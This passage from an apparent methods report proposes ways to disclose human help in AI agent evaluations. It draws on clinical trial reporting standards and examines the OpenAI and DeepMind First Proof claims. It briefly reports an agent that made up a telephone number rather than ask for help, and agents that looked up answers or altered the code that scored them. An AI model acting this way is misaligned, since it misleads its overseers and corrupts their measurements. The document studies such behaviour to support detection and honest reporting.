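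Small numbers of copies can detect only large effects. If four of five copies succeed with a hint and one of five succeeds without it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. *RippleCP* notes that the difference between two single copies can change sign when the experiment is repeated. Its protocol repeats unstable comparisons and does not let experimenters discard results that point the other way. A team should likewise fix the number of copies before it starts and report all of them.

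### A run that cannot be repeated

If a team has only one run and an operator helped in it, the bounds on the unaided success rate are 0% and 100%. The team cannot publish a useful rate, but it can still investigate whether the help mattered.

The best option is to fork the run at the intervention. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success at many points in a single run by continuing copies from each one. This takes 331 continuations on average, far too many for a two-week run, but a team assessing one hint needs only the checkpoint just before it. The study treats a run as past the point of no return when there is 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15%. By the same calculation, 16 copies are enough to meet that threshold if they all fail. If they failed without the hint and the original run succeeded after it, this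 would be strong evidence that the agent needed the hint.

If even 16 continuations are too expensive, the team can stop the copies early. Suppose an operator told an agent on the ninth day of its run that a configuration file was out of date. Each copy needs to run only until it finds the fault itself or a fixed period, such as six hours, has passed. This measures whether the agent would have found the fault, but not whether it would have finished the project.

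Some help can be assessed without copies. If an operator approved every proposal the agent made, a program that always answers yes would have given the same answers, so the approvals added no judgement. The operator might still have prevented a bad decision if the agent had proposed one.

Forking does not work if the agent has changed something outside the checkpoint, for example by altering a sample in a laboratory instrument or sending a message to a customer. The team can instead recreate the difficult step in a simulation and try it with and without the hint, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

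The team can also report what the agent achieved before the first intervention. This is called the "while on treatment" strategy. If an agent had met six of ten requirements when it received its first hint on the ninth day, it met those six unaided. ICH recommends that such estimates include the time until the event, since an agent has less time to make progress if the operator steps in on the second day. The remaining four count as assisted, even if the agent appeared to ignore the hint. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step with almost no direct effect on the outcome can have a large total effect by changing what the agent does next.

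All of these methods depend on what the team saved during the run. If the team cannot afford to repeat a run, it should set the restore and message commands to save a checkpoint automatically as their first step.

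## Writing the disclosure

After a team has counted its runs, it still has to report what its operators did, briefly enough that people will read it. Clinical researchers have had a common reporting standard, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), since 1996. Several groups proposed formats for AI evaluations in 2026, but most of these have no place to record an operator's hint.

### What CONSORT asks for

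Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, a checklist of 30 items and a diagram that follows participants through a trial. Eight of its entries matter most for an evaluation in which operators intervened:

| Entry | What a trial report states | What an agent report should state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons | Changes to the harness, limits, tasks or scoring after the first run, with dates and reasons |
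| 16b | Interim analyses and guidelines for stopping | Who could see scores or transcripts before the evaluation ended, and the stopping rule |
| 21b | Who is in each analysis, and in which group | Which runs are in the denominator, and how runs with help count |
| 22a | Numbers assigned to each group, treated as intended and analysed | Numbers of runs planned, started, altered and counted |
| 22b | Losses and exclusions, with reasons | Discarded runs, with reasons |
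| 23b | Why the trial ended or stopped | Why the evaluation ended, if it did not run to plan |
| 24a | The treatment as staff actually gave it | The model snapshot, harness and limits that each run actually had |
| 24b | Other care that patients received during the trial | Hints, rollbacks, file edits and other help |

In the CONSORT checklist, "intervention" means the treatment under test, which corresponds to the agent in an agent evaluation. An operator's hint corresponds to "concomitant care" in entry 24b, such as physiotherapy that a patient receives during a drug trial. A team that reads the checklist too literally could describe its agent under "intervention delivery" and never mention the hint.

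Operators may be able to open a transcript at any moment, so a list of every interim look would be long and probably incomplete. The report can instead give the roles that had access and what each could see.

### Events outside the team's control

The CONSERVE 2021 statement covers trials interrupted through no fault of the researchers, as many were by the pandemic in 2020. The EQUATOR Network (2021), which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists it as an extension of both CONSORT and SPIRIT, the corresponding standard for protocols. Under CONSERVE, researchers should report how they managed the event and what effect it had, and allow for that effect when they interpret the results. Researchers still use CONSERVE alongside the new CONSORT. One lung cancer trial, *Sequential chemo-immunotherapy followed by standard versus reduced thoracic radiotherapy*, has a completed checklist for each.

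In *Research interrupted*, Reid, Molloy and colleagues (2022) applied CONSERVE to a trial of in-bed cycling for patients in intensive care. When the hospitals stopped enrolling in March 2020, 26 patients still had treatment or assessments to come. For each remaining task, the researchers recorded whether staff attempted it, whether they completed it, and, if not, why. They counted a missed session as a deviation from the protocol if the hospital had barred research staff from the building, but not if the patient was too ill.

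An agent team can make the same distinction between a run that could not start because the model's provider was offline and one in which the agent reached its time limit.

The cycling trial also shows why a summary needs an accompanying table. The abstract reports that staff attempted 100% of the interventions in intensive care, but the table shows that they attempted cycling on only three of five days, because the hospital kept research staff out on the other two. Both figures are correct because the 100% is the share of patients for whom staff attempted the assigned treatment at least once, but few readers would guess the lower figure from the abstract.

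A pause takes little space to report. *A Series of Virtual Interventions for Chronic Lower Back Pain* gives the dates on which its trial stopped delivering massage and yoga, March 21 to August 3, 2020. It adds that 25 participants had finished before the pause, 13 returned after it and 17 did not. An agent team could write:

> The model provider was offline from 14:00 to 20:00 on June 5. Nine runs had already finished. Of the six in progress, four resumed from checkpoints and two did not resume.

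The team should add anything that differed after the restart, such as the tighter restrictions that followed OpenAI's July shutdown.

### How agent formats treat human help

The closest existing norm for agents comes from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts a long, real-world task and researchers study one or a few runs closely. Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting people clear obstacles unrelated to the capability under test, provided they record when, why and how they stepped in. Almost all the earlier evaluations they surveyed lacked at least one of the following: a clear statement of what was measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or cost reported alongside capability.

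In Kapoor and colleagues' first evaluation, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed five manual interventions. Four arose from Apple's rules, such as a login step that blocks simulated clicks, or from a crash in the harness. The fifth came when the agent could not find credentials that the team had already given it. Kapoor and colleagues say that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call, and disclosing this lets readers disagree. However, their abstract mentions only the one "avoidable" intervention, so readers have to go to the body of the paper to learn of the other four.

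Kapoor and colleagues had told their agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent made one up instead of asking. The team thinks its instructions may have encouraged this. A low intervention count can therefore mean that the agent hid a problem, so a disclosure should state what the team told the agent about asking for help.

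Google DeepMind's format comes from mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose a "human-AI interaction card" that lists, in order, what people asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. On one card, a mathematician poses a problem about networks and a model solves it. The mathematician then poses a harder version, DeepMind's agent Aletheia supplies an outline with the crucial ideas, and people work out the proof. Each result also gets one of three autonomy levels:

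- **H:** people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor.
- **C:** people and the AI both contributed something essential.
- **A:** the AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention".

The card works well for a handful of exchanges, and it is one of the few formats that put human input on the same page as the result. But it can omit how outputs were selected. The mathematicians also gave the harder problem to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful, but those attempts appear in a footnote in the paper and not on the card. Another card uses five entries to summarise an interaction that Feng and colleagues elsewhere call too messy to replicate exactly.

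Authors who use the levels must decide for themselves what counts as essential. Feng and colleagues give level A to solutions in which people corrected minor inaccuracies. That may be fair for a proof, where a reader can check the text before and after the correction. On a long agent run, one small correction can change the rest of the run, so a level cannot replace a list of what people did.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. They found none that reported, alongside the headline score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. One repository treated failures in two ways, so they sorted 51 entries. In 31, the software dropped failures without a visible count. In 11, it folded serious failures into the score, and in nine it logged them somewhere else.

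A rollout card is a package that contains the records of the runs, the rule that turned them into a score, and a "drops manifest" listing what the score left out. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the same outputs gave a pass rate of 34.2% or 13.3%, depending on which rule defined a pass. A drops manifest would show the three discarded runs in the 20-run example. It might not show a hint, because Masters and colleagues include messages, tool calls, failures and cancellations in the record but have no separate category for operators' acts. Teams could easily fix this, since they can add their own fields.

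OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports on agents describe the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the capability, and the checks on validity. The budget includes attempts and retries, so reports should include reruns, but the list has no obvious place for a rollback or a hint given during a run.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint body of ten governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper leaves agentic evaluations out of scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers to Kapoor and colleagues for open-world evaluations. It recommends that evaluators who refine their protocol document what they changed, why, and how the results changed, and that they tag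 each log as a debugging, development or final run. These recommendations cover a harness change between runs, but not an operator who intervenes during a run.

### How much benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The harness field did not apply to the older benchmarks.

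The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None identified its software environment by a digest, so a reader could not be sure of rebuilding the same one. AgentBench scored highest among them, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by category for each environment. SWE-bench scored 0.20.

The agent papers' average is lower because of fields other than the harness field, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls it down. In their scores, the harness field averaged 0.44, so removing it would lower the overall average slightly, to 0.36.

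The audit is a small pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and several scores were close calls. It covers papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them years old, but not the reports in which developers now announce results. None of its five fields is about interventions, so it cannot show how often teams fail to report them. Its most useful finding is that every score of zero was due to missing information rather than a false statement. If that holds more widely, software that fills in the fields automatically would help more than stricter reviewers.

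### A sentence beside the number

Readers need different amounts of detail, so a disclosure can have three levels: a sentence beside every headline number, a table of interventions in the report, and full records for an auditor. This scheme is a new proposal, though many of its parts come from earlier work.

The sentence states the unaided success rate over all planned runs, the number of runs that succeeded with help, and the number discarded. For the 20-run case it could read:

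> The agent succeeded unaided in 8 of 20 planned runs (40%), including 2 that were restored after crashes. Of the other 12 runs, it failed in 6 and succeeded in 3 with operators' help, and 3 were lost to infrastructure failures.

A chart label has less room, but most can fit "40% unaided, 55% with operators' help, 20 runs". The full sentence belongs in the caption. It should also be in the abstract and the press release, because many readers will see nothing else.

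A single run has no meaningful rate, so it needs a different kind of sentence. For the App Store evaluation, the team could write: "In one run, after two dry runs that stopped before submission, the agent published the app with five manual interventions, one of them to help it find credentials it already had."

If nobody intervened, the team should write "Operators recorded no interventions in any of the 20 runs." Without this statement, readers cannot tell a team that left its agent alone from one that kept no log. "Recorded" is the right verb because even a well-protected log can be incomplete.

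Teams that disclose interventions may look worse than teams that don't. Suppose a second team gets the same 20 outcomes and reports "65% on valid runs". Most readers will conclude that its agent is better than the one that scored 40%. Publishing the 55% as well helps a little, because it is closer to what a team that disclosed nothing would report.

A more effective remedy is for the publisher of the comparison to mark missing information. A leaderboard could print "interventions not stated" beside the 65% and list that score separately from unaided ones. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a benchmark's maintainers could do something like this without anyone else's agreement, by accepting a standard file with each submission and showing which fields are filled in.

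Journals offer some evidence that such pressure works. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 checklist items. They caution that this does not prove endorsement was the cause, and they say that CONSORT is not meant for grading trial quality. Leaderboards likewise should not rank teams by how few interventions they disclose, since that would reward teams for recording less.

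### A table of interventions

The second level starts with a flow diagram. In the CONSORT version, participants pass through enrolment, allocation to a group, follow-up and analysis. Agent runs need a stage for alterations, because an operator can change a run and still count it:

```
Planned: 20 runs
Started: 20 runs
  |
  +-- Not altered: 12
  |     6 succeeded
  |     6 failed
  |
  +-- Altered: 5
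  |     2 restored after a crash, succeeded
  |     3 given a rollback or hint, succeeded
  |
  +-- Discarded: 3
        3 infrastructure failures

Counted in the unaided success rate: 20 runs
  8 successes, 12 failures
```

Each run appears in only one branch. If an operator restores a run and the team later discards it, the run belongs under "discarded", with a note about the restore. Reruns and copies made from checkpoints need their own line so readers don't mistake them for planned runs.

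Feng and colleagues give real numbers for a diagram of this kind. They set Aletheia to work on 700 mathematical problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, 200 of which people could definitely mark right or wrong. Of those, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as its author had intended. With the count at every stage, a reader can calculate that those 13 are 6.5% of the solutions marked and 1.9% of the problems attempted.

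The table comes next. This one covers the 20-run case under the example protocol, with invented details for each run.

| Run | What happened | What the operator had seen | What the agent gained | Protocol status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2, run 3 | Operator rolled the run back at hour 12, after the agent deleted its test data | Transcript | A second try and 50 minutes | Important deviation | Passed with help |
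| Task 2, run 5 | Operator wrote at hour 19, "The configuration file is out of date" | Transcript | The cause of its failing tests | Important deviation | Passed with help |
| Task 3, run 4 | Operator wrote at hour 21, "Use the older version of the parser" | Transcript and test results | The solution to its last error | Important deviation | Passed with help |
| Task 1, run 2 | Server failed at hour 7. Operator restored the latest checkpoint | Machine dashboard | Only the time it had lost | Permitted | Passed unaided |
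| Task 4, run 1 | Network failed at hour 16. Operator restored the latest checkpoint | Machine dashboard | Only the time it had lost | Permitted | Passed unaided |
| Task 1, run 5 | Disk failed at hour 9. No checkpoint worked | Machine dashboard | Nothing | Discarded | None |
| Task 3, run 1 | Server failed at hour 14. No checkpoint worked | Machine dashboard | Nothing | Discarded | None |
| Task 4, run 4 | Harness crashed at hour 20. No checkpoint worked | Machine dashboard | Nothing | Discarded | None |

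A few notes complete the second level:

> The unaided success rate counts the three runs with help and the three discarded runs as failures. If all six had succeeded without help and with working equipment, the rate would have been 70%. Operators read transcripts during three runs, which the protocol forbade. The protocol also called for one rerun of each discarded run, but the team had not done these by publication. A colleague who had not seen the scores judged that the agent did not cause the three faults. The team gave the agent no instructions about asking for help.

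The rows are in order of importance so that trivial entries don't bury the three that matter. A two-week evaluation might include a hundred short pauses. The team can combine these in one row if they were of the same type, followed the same rule, and came from operators who had not seen the agent's work. The row should give the number of pauses, their total length, and the length of the longest one.

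CONSERVE covers only the reporting of major changes. Reid and colleagues suggest also using it to report what researchers did to limit the damage. For agents, a permitted restore is one such step, and listing it lets readers check whether it was neutral.

Some entries contain information that could do harm. In a computer-security evaluation, for example, a hint might include part of a working attack. The table can describe such a hint as "a 12-word message naming the vulnerable function" instead of quoting it, and state that the team withheld the text for security reasons. It can still report what the operator had seen and what the agent gained.

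The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld text, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody changed it. A short hint needs a long random number added before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could guess likely wordings, hash each one and look for a match. If the risk from publishing is temporary, a delay may be enough. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because other people could use agents to flood the App Store with submissions.

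### Full records for an auditor

The third level contains what someone would need to reconstruct the table independently:

- the protocol and its amendments, with proof of their dates
- every entry in the intervention log, including later corrections
- transcripts of all runs, including discarded branches and abandoned runs
- every version of the harness, and the checkpoints saved before interventions
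- the register of runs, and the provider's copies of model calls if there are any

Developers will object that these records reveal trade secrets, such as prompts, tools or the abilities of an unreleased model. The objection is reasonable for this level, but OpenAI's guidance is too broad in making its whole list of details subject to security and confidentiality concerns. A competitor could learn nothing useful from a count of hints. Confidentiality can justify vague wording in the table, but not leaving out the sentence.

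Masters and colleagues offer a practical compromise. Their cards state whether the public gets the full record, a redacted one, access on request, a summary derived from the record, or only a description of it, as well as what is missing and why. A company could publish a redacted record and let an auditor read the original under a confidentiality agreement. If the log is a Merkle tree, the company can prove that the published entries come from the log the auditor saw.

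The first level needs only a few counts, so effort is a better argument against the second and third. Software can do much of the extra work those levels require, though operators still have to write down their own reasons. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi patched two agent harnesses, with around 30 lines of code each, to save a description of each run when it ends. They estimate the extra cost per result at roughly zero.

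The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. For interventions, they should write the sentence and keep the full records, even if they have no time to prepare a table. The records can't be reconstructed from a table, but as long as they are kept, someone can still make the table a year later.

### Borrowed and new items

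The clinical items are borrowed by analogy, since nobody wrote them with agents in mind.

| Item in the disclosure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Changes after the start, interim looks, reasons for exclusions, what each run actually received | CONSORT 2025 |
| Outside events, the team's response and their effect | CONSERVE 2021 |
| What the operator had seen | The FDA's version of ICH E3, which asks what data were available to whom |
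| When, why and how people helped | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Raw prompts and outputs behind the important steps | Feng and colleagues |
| What the score left out, and what the team withheld | Masters and colleagues |
| Description of the harness | The Harness Card, with a list of later changes |
| Unaided success rate over all planned runs, beside every headline number | New |
| What the agent gained from each intervention | New |
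| What the team told the agent about asking for help | New as a requirement, though Kapoor and colleagues reported it |
| A stage for altered runs in the flow diagram | New |
| Rule for combining trivial entries | New |
| Three levels of detail | New |

Nobody has tested the new items on readers. A team could start by showing the model sentence to ten people outside the project and asking how often the agent succeeded alone. If several answer 55%, the sentence needs rewriting.

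## Checking another developer's claim

Outsiders usually see only a company's announcement and the records it chose to publish. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, shows how much readers can work out from that material. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results on the same ten First Proof problems. In June, the organisers set new problems and ran the systems themselves.

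### The February problems

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published the ten problems on February 5. Each came from an organiser's own research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less that was not yet online. Most were lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger one. The organisers posted encrypted answers and released them when the deadline passed at the end of February 13.

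Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know what AI systems could do without an expert's help. According to the project's FAQ, a system "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of a problem. But participants ran their own systems, and nobody enforced the rule. Abouzaid and colleagues said only that participants should ideally share complete transcripts, and that the problems were not yet a benchmark.

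In the organisers' own tests, public models solved problems 9 and 10. The organisers gave each system one attempt and did not prompt it again, although they expected further prompting to produce better answers.

### What OpenAI claimed and disclosed

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems one minute after the deadline. Scientific American reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave six of the attempts a high chance of being correct, and that the models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. On February 20, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the number to at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and said its proof for problem 2 was probably wrong.

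OpenAI also said that it had run the model "with limited human supervision", and described what this involved:

| What OpenAI disclosed | What readers still cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts | Which problems this affected, and what the suggestions contained |
| After feedback from experts, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs | Whether these requests pointed to a gap in the argument |
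| Staff arranged a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style | Whether ChatGPT found errors that the model then repaired |
| For some problems, staff chose the best of a few attempts | How many attempts there were, and for which problems |
| The model was still in training | Which version produced which proof |

OpenAI called its process "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". This account was candid and appeared within a week, but it did not record the interventions. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions", so readers got a reconstruction instead of the original messages.

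The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the human prompting "rule-breaking". That may be right, depending on the exact messages. A suggestion to retry a strategy might only repeat the model's own idea, but judging which idea is promising takes mathematical knowledge. Asking for more detail usually helps less, unless the request shows the model where its proof fails.

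A separate problem is that the model changed during the attempt. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that the model solved problems 9 and 10 over the first weekend and at least three more as training continued. The five proofs therefore came from more than one version, and readers cannot tell whether any single version could have produced all five.

Based on the disclosure alone, OpenAI's model could have solved anywhere from zero to five problems unaided. It plausibly solved at least two, since weaker public models had solved problems 9 and 10 by themselves.

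### DeepMind's criticism and its own protocol

In DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had by its own admission used "undisclosed human guidance". DeepMind was a competitor, and the paper called its own result on First Proof a "leading performance". The word "undisclosed" is also slightly unfair, because OpenAI had disclosed that there was guidance. The criticism does hold for the content of the guidance, which OpenAI had not published.

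Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, describe how DeepMind tried to rule out human help:

1. The team pasted each problem, word for word, into its agent Aletheia.
2. Aletheia worked without any human input.
3. A prompt written in advance told a Gemini model to check each answer, reject or repair it if necessary, and produce the finished document.
4. Experts judged the documents without asking the system to clarify anything.
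5. The team emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. Abouzaid later confirmed publicly that they had existed by then.

The team did this with two base models. Both runs offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four.

| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
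| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | 4 | 5 |

DeepMind's headline figure of six counts the better of the two runs' answers to each problem. The first page labels the figure "best of 2", but the abstract says only that Aletheia autonomously solved six problems, which neither run did alone. If the two dissenting experts are right about problem 8, each run solved four problems and the best-of-two total is five, the same as OpenAI's.

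Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose the preferred solutions, and that such choices can give "a potentially huge performance advantage". The choice was also difficult. When the team emailed its solutions, it thought both proofs for problem 7 were probably wrong, but three experts later accepted one of them.

DeepMind's appendix discloses a third agent, which used more computation on each answer. The team stopped it to save money after it had produced solutions to problems 2 and 9. The team then delayed run B on those problems until the final evening and did not read the results before the deadline, to avoid choosing among three answers. Without this disclosure, readers could not check whether the third agent affected the total. It did not, because runs A and B both solved problems 2 and 9.

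They can also check the effect of a mislabelled file. DeepMind's email accidentally left out run A's proof for problem 10, so there is no evidence outside the company that this proof existed before the deadline. The total of six is unaffected because the email included run B's proof.

DeepMind's protocol is much better than OpenAI's, but readers have to trust DeepMind that nobody intervened between the prompts and the published outputs. DeepMind also says the study does not represent all of Google's work on First Proof, so other teams may have made uncounted attempts.

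### When the organisers run the test

The two companies together solved eight of the ten problems at least partially, while users of public models solved three in total. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) lists possible reasons for the gap: better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed input from mathematicians. We cannot tell from the February records which of these explain it.

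Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took over running the AI systems for the second batch. In *First Proof Second Batch*, they describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

| Weakness in February | Change in June | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could send hints | First Proof ran each system on a fresh machine in its own cloud account, with no interaction | The harnesses had internet access, so a dishonest one could in principle have contacted a person |
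| Participants could choose among attempts | One run per system, with a 24-hour limit | A harness could compare its own attempts, but this was part of the system under test |
| The model could change during the test | Systems could call only publicly available models | A commercial model's internal workings stayed hidden |
| No complete record | First Proof published the harness code, logs, solutions, costs and referee reports | Readers still need time and expertise to check them |
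| Informal grading | At least two expert referees per solution, who did not know which system wrote it | Some answers fell on the border between passing and failing |

The organisers also reported that one system produced no solution to problem 6 because of a technical fault, so referees had 39 solutions to grade instead of 40. They reported trying to fix minor formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling. This was a human intervention, but it was unlikely to make a wrong proof correct.

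Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven problems and that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. Seven problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, warns that this total is not a 70% score for any one system.

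The new rules excluded the systems behind the companies' February claims. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. Google's Aletheia could not take part because it was not public, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage. The restriction made sense because the organisers wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use, but it meant that the second batch could not verify either company's claim.

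A third batch followed in October, again with no human input. First Proof (2026) announced that the ETH Zurich and Aarhus harness solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in June. The October scores are well supported, but the comparison with June is loose because the problems, the scoring rules and OpenAI's model had all changed.

### Words to question

A developer may use "autonomous" to describe how a system produced an answer, even if people chose that answer from multiple attempts. DeepMind, for example, used the word for solutions that its experts had selected from two runs. Readers should ask whether anyone chose among attempts, and whether that person could recognise a correct answer.

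"Limited supervision" could mean two messages or two hundred, so the useful questions are how many messages people sent and what they contained.

The phrase "out of the box" is just as vague. Feng and colleagues use it for a solution to problem 10 that two researchers obtained with Gemini 3 Deep Think. DeepMind's paper on Aletheia calls what seems to be the same result "not strictly autonomous", because the two researchers sampled the model's outputs and combined the best ones.

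Whether a problem counts as "solved" depends on who graded it. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), an outside team ran its own harness on the October problems, and a second language model compared the results with the published answers. The paper states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs, so readers should not compare them with the referees' scores.

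A good claim about operator intervention states which actions nobody took. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that proved 4,257 lemmas about software in a run of roughly 380 hours. The paper says that nobody inspected a goal, wrote a proof step or restarted the run by hand, and that the only human action was starting it. One operator message or manual restart in the logs would disprove this, whereas a claim of "limited supervision" is too vague for any log entry to disprove.

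### Denominators to ask for

Before relying on a success count, readers should ask:

- How many problems did the company try, including those it did not announce?
- How many runs did each problem get, and on how many versions of the model?
- How many answers did people examine before choosing one?
- How many runs crashed, or ended because someone stopped them?
- Did other teams in the company try the same problems?

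OpenAI answered the first question when it released 372 mathematical results in October 2026. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. That is still a remarkable number of research results, but readers would judge the model's reliability very differently if they saw "63% fully solved" rather than "6% fully solved".

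Leech and colleagues also found that OpenAI had released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether a person suggested the key idea.

When successes come from a larger project, the total number of problems attempted may be unavailable. Feng and colleagues say that three of their research papers came from successes in a wider benchmarking effort, and that there was no autonomous progress on most problems in that effort, but they do not say how many problems there were.

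### Traces of an unreported intervention

Published transcripts can contain signs of help that the announcement left out, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Trace | What an operator may have done | Innocent explanation | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long gap between timestamps | Paused the run, read the transcript or edited files | A slow calculation or a provider outage | Machine and provider logs for the gap |
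| A new model name, harness revision or tool | Replaced part of the system during the run | An automatic update | Settings at the start and end, with dated changes |
| A break in context, such as a reply to a message that is not there | Sent a hint and removed it, or rolled the run back with a note | The harness shortened or summarised old messages | The full requests sent to the model |
| Missing run numbers | Discarded failed runs | Test runs, or several projects sharing one counter | A list of every run started |

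Comparing a run's reported hours with its first and last timestamps can reveal a gap. Aria's 380 hours amount to 15.8 days, which fits the paper's figure of about 16 days. If the first and last timestamps of such a run were 20 days apart, the developer would need to explain the other four.

The most informative sign of an undisclosed intervention is a message that responds to something missing from the transcript. Suppose an agent has spent three hours trying to repair a parser, and its next message begins, "Good point, the configuration file is out of date." If nothing earlier in the transcript mentions that file, the agent has probably read something the transcript omits. A sudden correct idea is weaker evidence, because models often change approach without being told to.

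Readers can use run numbers to estimate roughly how many runs went unpublished. If a company numbers its runs from 1 and publishes transcripts of runs 3, 11, 18 and 27, it began at least 27 runs. If those four were a random sample, a standard estimate of the total would be 27 + 27/4 − 1, or about 33. Published successes are rarely a random sample, so the minimum of 27 is safer.

### What transcript review can find

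Long transcripts take too much time to read in full, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses such models to look for agents that cheat. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with models that flag too much, having people check the flags, and refining the models' instructions. CAISI also combines the judgements of several models and gives them the intended solution, so that they can recognise when an agent has succeeded in some other way.

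The same approach would work for interventions. A reviewer model could flag every message to the agent after the initial instructions, every long gap, and every point where the agent uses information it has not visibly found. It should cite message numbers so that a person can check each flag quickly.

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. Suppose 3 of 200 transcripts contain an unreported hint. Someone who reads 20 at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer model that catches 90% of the hints and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts would flag about 13 on average, including about 10 false alarms. A person could read those 13 and would probably find most of the hints.

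Shared transcripts also let outsiders find problems that nobody was looking for. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not clearly state whether to allow internet access, and CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark without it while CAISI ran it with it. The same benchmark had a loophole that exposed later versions of the code, and public logs let people measure afterward how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

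*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects many such discoveries. Some agents looked up answers online or altered the code that scored them. In other cases, faults in the test made agents look worse than they were. For example, errors and ambiguities in the tasks of a simulated airline customer service benchmark caused it to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could pass a task five times out of five.

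Their list of threats doesn't include help from an operator. They divide a log into what the agent receives before it acts, the loop in which it works, and what it produces, so a hint sent halfway through has no obvious place. Reviewers who follow the list will find an unreported hint only if they add operator help to the list themselves. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that the field still lacks a standard method, so "we reviewed the transcripts" can mean almost anything. A useful statement gives the number of transcripts reviewed, the instructions to the reviewers, and how often people agreed with the flags.

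Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that log analysis is sufficient. Reviewers cannot find an intervention that nobody logged. They would also have found little wrong with the log of a single successful proof from OpenAI's February sprint, because that log would not show that the proof had been chosen as the best attempt.

### Who can check inside companies

An outsider with access to a company's staff and servers can look for evidence of help that transcripts omit, such as commands an engineer ran on the agent's machine or a discussion about which run to keep. Three arrangements from late 2026 offer this kind of access or may lead to it.

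Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

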